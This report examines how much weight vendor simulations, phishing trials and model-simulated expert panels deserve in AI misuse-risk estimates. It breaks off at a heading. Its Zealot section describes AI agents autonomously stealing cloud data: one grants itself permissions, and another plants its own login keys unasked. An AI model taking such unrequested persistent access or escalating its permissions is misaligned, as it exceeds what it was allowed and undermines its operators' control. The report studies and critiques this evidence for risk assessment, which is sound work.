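# How much weight to give vendor-run simulations when estimating AI misuse risk

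## What a misuse-risk estimate needs, and who supplies the evidence

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, defrauding people or developing a weapon. Governments and AI companies use estimates of how much AI adds to such harm to decide which models are safe to release and what safeguards to require. Much of the evidence comes from vendors, companies that sell AI models or protection against AI-enabled attacks. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported in *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) that its researchers had used AI to carry out a simulated ransomware attack in 25 minutes, which it described as a 100-fold increase in speed.

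A reader can conclude little from that about the danger of ransomware without knowing what the attack was 100 times faster than, whether it would have worked against a company whose staff were trying to stop it, and whether slowness was holding attackers back. "100 times faster" is a headline multiplier, the single ratio a company uses to publicise a result. It comes from a simulation, which is a staged attack or modelled scenario with no real attacker or unwitting victim.

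### Uplift is a comparison

Misuse uplift is how much more a person can do toward a harmful goal with AI than without it. The condition without AI is called the baseline. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives internet access without AI as the typical example, since a would-be attacker already has the internet. A person who has tried a task once is no longer new to it, so researchers usually compare groups of people instead of testing the same person with and without AI. In a randomised trial, they assign participants by chance to work with or without AI and estimate uplift from the difference between the groups' results.

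A good score on a task done with AI is weak evidence of misuse risk unless people have also tried the task without it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most volunteers without access to an AI system completed the laboratory protocol. If the researchers had tested only people using AI, they might have credited the AI with something beginners could do anyway. Comparing results with a baseline is a basic precaution, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, most current evaluations still don't do it systematically.

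The right baseline also depends on the question. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging openly released models by their marginal risk, the additional risk they bring relative to older technologies, closed models or some other reference point. Comparing against a world without AI shows how much risk AI as a whole adds. Comparing against the models already on the market shows how much one more release adds, which can be close to zero even when the effect of AI as a whole is large. A hospital setting its security budget instead needs to know the total number of attacks it will face, whatever tools the attackers use.

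The word "uplift" has no settled meaning either. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used it for studies of how bad actors could carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no people.

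### Ratios and differences

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 untrained people can complete a hard task with internet search alone, and 4 in 1,000 can complete it with an AI model. On an easier task, the same model raises the number from 400 in 1,000 to 700. The model multiplies the success rate by 4 on the hard task and by 1.75 on the easier one. But it adds only 3 successes per 1,000 people (0.3 percentage points) on the hard task, compared with 300 (30 percentage points) on the easier one.

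Write *p₀* for the chance of success at baseline and *p₁* for the chance with AI. Then

ratio *R* = *p₁* / *p₀*

difference *D* = *p₁* − *p₀* = *p₀* × (*R* − 1)

Readers need the baseline as well as the ratio to work out the difference. The ratio can never exceed 1/*p₀*, because *p₁* can never exceed 1. If 40% of people complete a task unaided, even a perfect assistant can multiply the success rate by only 2.5. Very large multipliers for success rates therefore come only from tasks that almost everyone fails without help, though ratios of speed have no such limit.

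The ratio can still be the right number to report. If success at the hard task could kill thousands of people, a rise from 1 to 4 in 1,000 matters far more than a rise of 30 percentage points on a task that does little damage. But studies report their results in forms that readers can't compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a table of trials with human participants. One entry is a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for novices, and another is a finding of no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if AI had no effect, so it gives neither a ratio nor a difference to compare with the first result.

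### From uplift to expected harm

Even a well-measured uplift is a fact about what people can do, and harm depends on more than that. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends deriving the notion of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. A simple model of this kind multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

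*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack, with harm in US dollars. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $100,000 of damage per success. They succeed 40 times a year, for an expected harm of $4 million. If AI doubles the chance of success, expected harm doubles to $8 million. If it also draws in another 100 attackers, the total is $12 million, of which $8 million is marginal risk.

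Because the factors are multiplied together, a change in one changes the total risk by the same ratio, as long as the other three stay constant. But they may well change too. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate could attract more attackers, and some of the newcomers would probably be less skilled, which would lower the average success rate. In their estimates, no single factor was the main source of added risk in all nine scenarios. This is evidence against judging risk from the chance of success alone, but it is weak because most of the estimates came from a language model simulating cybersecurity experts.

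The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step in the attack chain, which runs from choosing a target to causing the harm. Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker has to get through every step in the model, so they multiply the chances of passing each one, given success at the step before. With five steps at 50% each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that makes one of those steps certain raises the figure to about 6%. If attackers already passed the step 95% of the time, making it certain raises the chance of success by only about a twentieth. A striking result on a single step could therefore raise the chance of success a lot or barely at all, depending on how often attackers already failed at that step. Speed is not one of the four factors. It adds to expected harm only if it lets attackers make more attempts, gives defenders less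 time to react or makes attacking worthwhile for more people.

No single kind of study can estimate every part of the formula. Trials with human participants mainly help estimate the chance of success, usually for a few steps of the chain, and the time an attempt takes, which limits how many attempts one attacker can make. They cannot show how many people want to attack. Simulations can show that a step is technically feasible and how quickly it can be done, and they estimate the chance of success against the target the testers built.

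Incident data is the most direct source for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm done. It consists of records of real attacks or attempts, held by responders, AI companies, insurers or police, and it is patchy. Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation and can only report the attacks they detect. Different sources gave very different values for the same statistic. Bengio and colleagues also note that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because a rise in attacks can have other explanations, such as better detection.

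*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an indirect way to estimate the number of attackers. A developer estimates how much time a novice would need to cause a given harm, first without the company's AI assistant and then with it, and combines each figure with an estimate of how much time novices are willing to spend. For example, if the assistant shortens the work from two years to six months, some people who would have given up will now finish. The uplift is the difference between the two levels of risk. The method's weak point is the estimate of willingness, which would be very hard to observe in the people who might attempt the harm.

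### Three kinds of validity

A study's result can mislead in several ways, whichever factor it informs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes these using established terms from social science. Internal validity is how well a study shows that AI, rather than something else, caused the difference between the groups. Construct validity is how well the measured outcome represents the ability that matters, such as how well a written test represents practical laboratory skill. External validity is how well a result holds for people, tasks, settings and AI models other than those studied.

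Strength on one of these does not make up for weakness on another. A trial can assign its participants perfectly and still measure a skill that no attacker needs. It can also measure the right outcome but lose internal validity because members of the control group secretly used a chatbot. A staged attack with no comparison run has a more basic problem, because without a second result there is no difference to explain.

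### Who ran the test, and whether people took part

The available evidence differs in whether the party running the test gains from the result, and in whether the testers measured human behaviour or assumed it.

Security vendors, such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, sell more when the threat looks large, whereas model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have reason to show that their products are safe enough to release. The two groups overlap, since OpenAI and Google have both announced AI agents that find and fix security flaws.

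Vendors see attacks that nobody else sees, so it would be impractical to ignore everything they publish, and a commercial interest does not make a result false. Bengio and colleagues mark 11 of the 14 sources quoted in their table on cyber threat trends as industry-affiliated. Independence is also a matter of degree. Murray and colleagues work mostly at non-profit and academic institutions, but two of them are at Cisco, which sells security products, and some of the data in their baseline models come from security vendors.

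Most attacks depend on how people behave on both sides. An attacker has to pick a target and keep going after the first failures, and someone on the other side opens the message, ignores it or reports it. When testers leave these people out, they have to substitute simulated human parameters, which are figures for time taken, chance of success or chance of being deceived that come from assumption, estimation or a model instead of measurements on people. How much this matters depends on the attack. When an AI agent carries out the technical steps by itself, there is less attacker behaviour to leave out, and the missing people are mainly defenders.

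Even studies that test people have to use stand-ins for those who might misuse AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers interested in terrorism cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to assume which traits matter and look for volunteers who share them. AI company staff are convenient to recruit but may be a poor choice, because they may have more technical skill than many of the people they stand in for.

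The two questions give four combinations, and incident data make a fifth kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Does the tester gain from the result? | Human behaviour | What it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor simulation, such as a security company's staged attack | Yes | Assumed | Feasibility and speed of particular steps |
| Vendor trial with participants, such as a developer's test of its own model on volunteers | Yes | Measured, on stand-ins | Chance of success on the tasks tested |
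| Simulation by a public or non-profit body | No direct commercial gain | Assumed | Feasibility and speed; all four factors if experts estimate the rest |
| Randomised trial by outside researchers | No direct commercial gain | Measured, on stand-ins | Chance of success and time per attempt |
| Incident data | Depends on who holds the records | Real, but AI's part is often unclear | Number of attackers, attempts and harm per success |

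Incident data fall outside the four combinations because nobody staged the events. The data involve real attackers and real victims, which no trial can offer. But they lack a baseline, because an investigator who finds that a criminal used AI cannot rerun the attack without it.

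## Security companies' attack simulations and phishing figures

Palo Alto Networks' simulated 25-minute ransomware attack is a useful first case because the company also publishes figures from its real investigations. Readers can use those figures to work out the probable baseline for the claim that the simulated attack was 100 times faster.

### The 25-minute attack

Unit 42, the company's research and incident-response arm, had published the 25-minute figure three months before the post described above. Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), which summarizes findings from 500 major incidents, states that a "controlled experiment" showed AI-assisted attackers could steal data within 25 minutes. A controlled experiment normally includes a second condition for comparison, but the company described none. In the May post, the company called the test a simulation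 and said the 100-fold gain was "powered entirely by AI".

The company disclosed little else about it. The researchers used AI at every stage of the attack chain, and the clock ran from the initial compromise to exfiltration, which is the copying of data out of the victim's network. The time needed to choose a victim and break in is therefore not part of the 25 minutes. The post leaves out:

- The network. The company gave no details of its size, its security or any weaknesses the researchers had planted in it.
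- The defenders. Outsiders can't tell whether security software was running or whether anyone was trying to stop the attack.
- The number of runs. If the researchers ran the attack 20 times and reported the fastest, then 25 minutes is a record rather than a typical time.
- The failures. An attack that takes 25 minutes but works one time in ten is much less dangerous than one that always works.
- A human team. The company reported no time for skilled people attacking the same network without AI, which is the comparison that would show uplift.

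Most of the post is imagined examples of what AI agents could do at each stage. In one, a chief financial officer ignores a phishing email, so the agent rewrites it in a more casual tone and sends it as a chat message. These examples are forecasts, and the company did not present them as events from the test. It also acknowledged that AI was still amplifying traditional attack techniques rather than fundamentally changing them.

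### Reconstructing the multiplier

Palo Alto Networks did not say what the simulated attack was 100 times faster than. Its two publications from early 2025 give several durations for real cases, all measured from break-in to data theft. Dividing each by the simulated attack's 25 minutes gives very different multipliers.

| Possible baseline | Duration | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average real case, 2021 | 9 days (12,960 minutes) | 518 |
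| Average real case, 2024 | 2 days (2,880 minutes) | 115 |
| Fastest quarter of real cases, 2024 | Under 5 hours | Under 12 |
| Fastest fifth of real cases, 2024 | Under 1 hour | Under 2.4 |
| Human team attacking the same network | Not reported | Unknown |

Only the two-day average gives a result close to 100, so the company probably used it as the baseline. That average is not clearly defined. In the May post the company called it a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise. In Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the same abbreviation stands for a median, the duration that half of all cases exceed.

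The fair comparison for the 25-minute result is with the fastest real attacks if it was the best of several runs, and with the average real attack if it was a typical run. The gain over the fastest attacks is small. The company did not report enough to determine which kind of run it was.

None of the first four baselines isolates the effect of AI. They aren't free of AI use, because the May post lists ways real criminals were already using it. The criminals were also attacking different networks, with different defenders, at whatever pace suited them.

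The time between a break-in and a theft includes more than the attackers' work. Attackers sleep, deal with other victims and sometimes sell their access to another gang, which then has to start exploring. Defenders also block some of their attempts and force them to find another way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intrusion lasts 48 hours. The attackers work for 4 hours, lose another 4 to security tools and spend the remaining 40 doing nothing on that network. An AI that completes the 4 hours of work in 25 minutes, in a laboratory with no defenders, is about 10 times faster at the work. Dividing the full 48 hours by 25 minutes gives a speedup of about 115 times, because it also counts the idle time and the delays caused by defenders as time the AI saved.

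Some of that credit may be deserved, because software can run overnight and an attacker who hands the whole job to AI agents would save some of the idle time. But some waiting is deliberate. In the May post's examples, one agent delays running its malicious code until the user opens Outlook, and another sends stolen files out in small chunks to avoid detection. An attack that used these methods could easily take longer than 25 minutes.

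The models available when Unit 42 ran the test were also much weaker than today's, so a repeat might take less than 25 minutes. There would still be no human time to compare it with.

How much the extra speed matters depends on how quickly defenders respond. Cutting an attack from an hour to 25 minutes changes the outcome only for organisations that can respond between those two times. A company that needs a day to notice an intrusion will lose its data either way. The gain could matter more for the slower real cases, because the range between the two times is wider.

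### From simulation to sales material

The company dropped the label "simulation" when it reused the number. In *The Ransomware Speed Crisis*, a September 2025 post on the company's blog, De Angelo (2025) wrote that some attacks achieve their goals in as little as 25 minutes. For this claim, she linked to a list of predictions that the company had published in November 2024. She also changed the baseline, comparing the 25 minutes with the 2021 average of nine days. That is about a 518-fold difference, but the heading claimed a 100-fold acceleration. The article ends by recommending the company's detection products and its managed security service.

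Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 AI Threat Readiness* (2025), a November datasheet for a consulting service, says the company's research shows AI "can speed attack timelines by 100x", but doesn't mention a simulation. The footnote cites the incident report from February 2025, so a reader could easily take the number for a finding from real cases. The company's *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026), a sales whitepaper from January, opens by stating that ransomware attacks "now complete in as little as 25 minutes". A month later, *Ransomware Attacks* (De Angelo, 2026) listed 25 minutes as the time of the fastest attacks in 2024, alongside averages from real investigations.

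If a fifth of the cases in 2024 took less than an hour, a few real attacks may well have taken 25 minutes. The AI in the simulation would then have been no faster than the fastest criminals. Presenting 25 minutes as a fact about real attacks in 2024 therefore weakens the company's evidence that AI made attacks 100 times faster.

The company's incident responders were more careful than its marketers. Palo Alto Networks' 2026 incident report still described the 25-minute attack as a simulation, and printed it beside real cases whose median time remained two days. Yet the report also said that the real data "reflects this acceleration", because the fastest quarter of intrusions had sped up. That trend does not validate the simulation, because AI is not the only possible cause. De Angelo herself listed two others in 2025: criminals who sell access to networks they have already broken into, and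 gangs that rent out ready-made ransomware.

Trade journalists then repeated the figure. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, an article about the 2026 report, refers to "some simulated AI-assisted attacks" that took 25 minutes, although the company had described only one. At least half a dozen sources now give the figure, but they all appear to rely on the same test, so together they provide no more evidence than the original post.

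### Zealot, a better-documented simulation

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a much fuller account of another simulated attack. Its researchers had built Zealot, a set of AI agents that break into cloud systems. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and repeats until it reaches its goal. Zealot's supervisor agent directs three specialist agents, which handle network scanning, web applications and cloud accounts.

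The researchers ran Zealot in an isolated Google Cloud environment in which they had deliberately left weaknesses. They placed it on a machine inside that environment and told it, in a few sentences, to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. They gave no instructions about how to do so. The attack had four phases:

1. The network agent scanned its surroundings and found a connected network, with a machine on it that was running a web application.
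2. The web agent discovered a flaw that let it make the application's server send requests on its behalf. It used this to obtain an access token, a temporary credential belonging to the server.
3. The cloud agent used the token to list the available datasets and chose one labelled "production". The system denied it access.
4. The cloud agent created a new storage area and exported the data there. When it found that it could not read the copy either, it granted itself permission and completed the theft.

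This is better evidence than the 25-minute attack because readers know what the target was, what the agents did and where they ran into trouble. It shows that agents could chain several known techniques and work around at least one obstacle without being told how. In the researchers' tests, an agent also planted its own login keys on a machine, without being asked, so that it could return later.

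Unit 42 acknowledged some limits. The attacks were not new, and the researchers had planted the weaknesses. They wanted a fully autonomous system, but people had to step in when agents got stuck in loops. For instance, the network agent often got stuck on an address that a human observer could immediately see was irrelevant.

Unit 42 also did not name the language models, report how many times it ran the attack or count how often people intervened. It did not describe anyone defending the environment. It gave no completion times and no results from human testers, yet it wrote that tools like Zealot exploit known weaknesses "faster and more consistently than a human attacker would". The company also claimed an advantage over people for the 25-minute attack without publishing a baseline.

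The planted weaknesses also limit how well the results generalize to real environments. Unit 42 wrote that these weaknesses exist in most cloud environments, and the company's 2026 incident report partly supports this. Of more than 680,000 cloud identities (users, roles and services) analyzed, 99% had more permissions than they needed. But Zealot needed a vulnerable web application, a credential it could reach through that application and excessive permissions, all in the same environment. If each were present in 60% of environments, independently of the others, only about 22% would have all three. Unit 42 similarly advises defenders that removing any one link stalls the whole attack.

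The human help is weak evidence of AI's limits, because the models are unnamed and newer ones may get stuck less often. But Unit 42's conclusion used the phrase "minimal human guidance" without giving a figure for it. SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* repeated the phrase in its first paragraph and took its headline from the same conclusion.

### One phishing experiment, two baselines

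Phishing is easier to study than network intrusion because researchers can send deceptive emails to real people and count how many click, instead of assuming how victims behave. The most striking result comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), a study of spear phishing (phishing with messages tailored to their recipients).

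They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers on university campuses and university email lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of about 25:

- The control group received an adapted spam email, and 12% clicked the link.
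- The second group received an email by human experts, and 54% clicked.
- The third received emails that an AI tool had researched, written and sent without help, and 54% clicked.
- The fourth received emails from the same tool after a person had checked them and sometimes made changes, and 56% clicked.

The automated emails' click rate was 4.5 times that of the spam email, a difference of 42 percentage points. The researchers also expressed the 4.5-fold ratio as "350% better". The human experts' email had the same click rate as the automated emails. The comparison with spam shows the effect of replacing a poor phishing email with a good one, while the comparison with the experts' email shows what changes when AI replaces a skilled human author.

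Quoting only the 54% and the 12% therefore suggests that AI caused the whole gain, even though human experts achieved the same gain without it. The spam email also differed from the others in content as well as author. The experts offered students a research position with an application deadline, while the spam email referred to a research seminar. The experiment can't separate the effect of the offer from the effect of the writing.

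The comparison with human experts is also weak because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message using information it had found online. An expert who spent time on each target might have done better. The result is evidence that the AI tool matched one well-chosen general email, which is a lower standard than the best spear phishing people can produce.

The groups were also small. With 25 people, a click rate of 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, and the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way (this and the ranges below use 95% confidence). The control group's 12% was three clicks out of 25, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. The ratio between the two rates, 4.5, could therefore be as low as 1.5 or as high as 14. The automated emails almost certainly did better than the spam email, but it is unclear by how much.

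The finding of no difference between the AI emails and the experts' email is even less certain. For two groups of this size, each with a rate of 54%, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, so the AI emails could have been substantially better or worse without the experiment detecting it. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect a large effect, which is adequate for the comparison with spam but can't establish that two methods are equally good.

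The experiment gives clearer evidence about the time and money each email requires. When the researchers prepared four targets by hand, each took about 34 minutes of searching and writing. The automated tool needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. In the risk formula, AI may not have raised the chance of success above a skilled person's, but it greatly increased the number of attempts one attacker could make.

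### How the phishing numbers spread

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same experiment as the 2024 paper, with the same 101 participants and click rates, so a literature search that finds both has found only one experiment.

The figures in vendors' reports are harder to trace to a source. Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report* gives the same pair of numbers, 54% against 12%. Two separate experiments would be unlikely to match on both, so the pair should not be counted as a second result unless Microsoft turns out to have run its own test. The pair also omits the human experts' 54%, so readers can't tell from it that AI's apparent advantage depends on the baseline.

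In her 2025 article for Palo Alto Networks, De Angelo wrote that 82.6% of phishing emails used AI in some form and that 78% of people open AI-generated ones. She linked to a web page of AI cyberattack statistics, not a study. She repeated the 78% in her 2026 article without a link. Opening an email is much less risky than clicking a link in it, so the 78% isn't comparable to the 54%. It also has no baseline. If 75% of people open ordinary phishing emails, AI makes almost no difference to how many are opened.

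### Larger field experiments

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes several newer experiments that tested far more people. Weinz and colleagues sent AI-written phishing emails to organisations in a study of 36,699 people, and click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies. Bethany and colleagues studied 9,129 people at a university and found that AI-written emails could match human-written ones. But these studies used fixed templates, so they did not test whether AI can tailor a message to each recipient.

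Czybik and colleagues tested this on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. They searched the web for each person's email address and found information about 4,010 of them. AI models used that information to write emails to most of these people. A senior security researcher wrote the emails to 100 others in this group, chosen at random, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The remaining employees received a generic email, either a password-reset scam from earlier training or a survey invitation written by AI.

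The headline result was that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. That figure matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including those the human researcher wrote, divided by the rate for all generic emails. The study's appendix allows a closer comparison.

| Type of email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | People with information online | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
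| Personalised by a human researcher | People with information online | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic | People with information online | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic | People without information online | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

(Czybik and colleagues print 10.0% for the AI emails, which is the share of emails sent. The rates here are all shares of emails delivered.)

The personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. People with information online clicked more often even on generic emails. Within that group, AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.8 (plausible range roughly 1.25 to 2.5). This effect is smaller than the headline suggests.

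Earlier training campaigns at the same university give another possible baseline. In 2024, generic password-reset emails had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other employees. The AI emails' click rates were only 1.5 to 2 times as high. This comparison is less reliable because the campaigns ran at a different time, but it shows how much a ratio can depend on which ordinary phishing email a researcher chooses.

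The AI's click rate was less than half the human researcher's. This seems to conflict with Heiding and colleagues' finding that AI emails matched those of human experts. But the human researcher in the German study personalised every message, while Heiding and colleagues' experts did not. Heiding and colleagues also used two of the leading commercial models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles of its targets. The 10.4% click rate is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models could achieve now.

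The participants also differed, which helps explain why the click rates were so far apart. The university had warned its employees that phishing tests were coming and told them to delete suspicious emails, while Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails. Neither figure is a general rate at which people fall for AI phishing. The researchers in the German study also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter. This could have raised the study's rates but probably made little difference, because the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they exposed it to the attacks.

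The effect varied even within the university. Czybik and colleagues divided the people they had information about into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles. In the group with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the AI's personalised emails, compared with about 5.5% for generic ones. In the group with the shortest profiles, the rates were 12.7% and 5.5%. The researchers attribute this to the AI making poorer use of long profiles and drifting away from concrete details.

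A survey somewhat supports the idea that the quality of the details matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults in the United States simulated phishing emails with four levels of personal detail. With each additional level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made participants suspicious. Participants knew the emails were simulated, and they were answering a survey rather than handling their own email. The survey also included no human-written emails. It can help explain why some AI phishing emails are more convincing than others, but it can't measure uplift.

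The AI's big advantage over the human researcher in the German study was that it saved labour. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. The AI emails cost about 3 cents each, or about 30 cents per click. An attacker could use the AI to write to all 3,310 people in the AI group for about $100 and get 330 clicks. The researcher would need about 386 hours to write to the same people and would get around 800 clicks. A criminal who wants one particular executive to click would still do better with the researcher, but one who needs a click from any employee would probably choose the AI.

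## Simulated people in place of measured ones

The phishing experiments counted clicks by real people. Many estimates of misuse risk rely instead on simulated or estimated human behavior. A language model may play the victim, an expert or a language model may guess how often attackers succeed, or someone may estimate how long a task would take a person.

### Victims, attackers and working time

A simulated victim is a language model instructed to respond like a person of a certain age, education or attitude. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the growing use of such personas in security research, where one team proposed them as "crash dummies" for testing threats. AI developers have also tested persuasion by having one model try to talk another into handing over money. Such a test measures how often a model pays,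 which is evidence about fraud only if people would pay in the same conversations.

A simulated expert is a language model that guesses figures such as attackers' success rates. Murray and colleagues relied on these simulated experts for most of their cyber risk models.

The same team also used estimated human times when ranking the tasks in BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, by difficulty. One of their four methods was to have a language model estimate how long a person would need for each task. They merged the four rankings and had a cybersecurity expert rank some of the tasks as a check.

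Guessed times need only be in roughly the right order for ranking, but they must be accurate for a speed comparison. An AI that takes 30 minutes on a task labelled "10 hours" appears 20 times faster than a person, but if a skilled person would really need 4 hours, it is only 8 times faster. Even a measured time depends on who was timed. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, labels each task with the fastest human team's time, so AI would look faster if compared with an average team.

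### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues' cyber models show how many estimates can go into one risk figure. The team followed a method described by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which is meant to support claims such as the probability that annual cyber damage will exceed a given sum. It has six steps:

1. The team chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
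2. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. They estimated the risk without useful AI from historical data and case studies. One expert reviewed each of these baseline models.
4. They chose Cybench and BountyBench as measures of what an AI model can do.
5. They asked experts, real or simulated, how each risk factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.
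6. They combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert thought plausible, and multiplies the values together. Many repetitions give a spread of possible annual losses.

People are most needed in the fifth step, and hardest to get. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability for each. A full set was therefore 50 estimates per expert, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value and a level of confidence.

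Because this took so much expert time, the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They prompted one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Some of the results depend heavily on the team's choices. In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But the team had selected only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the count doesn't measure how common uplift is across cyberattacks in general.

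The biggest increase at that level of AI was in phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI can research targets and write personalised emails. That is reasonable, and the phishing experiments on real people partly support it. But the size of the increase came from a language model's general associations with AI, and the benchmark scores added little.

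In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the damage per attack, they used a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

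Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline damage is most likely $20,000 but could be anything from $10,000 to $200,000. The mean is about $48,000. A simulated expert predicts that AI will raise the most likely figure to $22,000 but gives a range of only $15,000 to $40,000, so the mean is now about $24,000. The expert predicted a 10% rise in the most likely damage, but the model's mean falls by half because the expert's range leaves out the rare, very costly attacks.

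### Human and simulated experts disagreed

Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared directly. For probabilities, such as the chance of passing a step in the attack, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human experts on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps carried through to total risk, where the human experts estimated far larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

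A tenfold disagreement doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth, and both may have been far off. The human experts' average increase was above the middle half of their results, so a minority of very high values was pulling it up. One expert estimated the risk with AI at only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

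The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. All five were prompts to the same model and shared its blind spots, so their agreement could be mistaken for consensus. They also sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though they had been told that the first AI could solve both.

If the simulated panel was equally conservative about the other eight scenarios, those estimates are too low, but there is no human panel to check them against. The team also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and did not model defenders improving their security in response, both of which push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against reading them as forecasts of real risk levels or using the exact numbers for decisions.

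### How errors multiply

When an estimate is the product of several assumed factors, small errors in each factor can compound into a large error in the estimate. For example, if an analyst sets each of four factors at twice its true value, the estimate will be 16 times too high.

| Factor | True value | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 |
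| Chance of success | 2% | 4% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $16 million |

An expert might accept each of the assumed values as plausible, yet the result is 16 times too high because four twofold errors multiply to 16. In general, if *k* factors are each wrong by a factor *f* in the same direction, their product is wrong by *f* to the power *k*. Similarly, overestimating the chance of success by 10% at each of ten steps in an attack chain makes the estimate for the whole attack about 2.6 times too high.

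Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the four factors were equally likely to be twice or half its true value, independently of the others, the product would be exactly right 6 times in 16 and too high or too low by a factor of 16 only 2 times in 16. But estimates from one source are rarely independent. If a language model's estimates assume criminals are less ambitious than they are, the number of attackers and the number of attempts will probably both be too low. A vendor that tests against an undefended network will overestimate the chance of success at several steps.

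Monte Carlo simulation does not correct an error shared by all its input ranges. It draws values from those ranges, so if they are all too high, the result will be too high, however many times the simulation is run.

Some errors that distort total expected harm leave the uplift ratio unchanged. If an analyst overestimates harm per success by a factor of two both with and without AI, estimated total harm doubles in both cases and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio is wrong only when the errors differ between the two conditions. This can easily happen, because the baseline usually comes from historical data and the figure with AI from someone's judgement.

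### How well models imitate people

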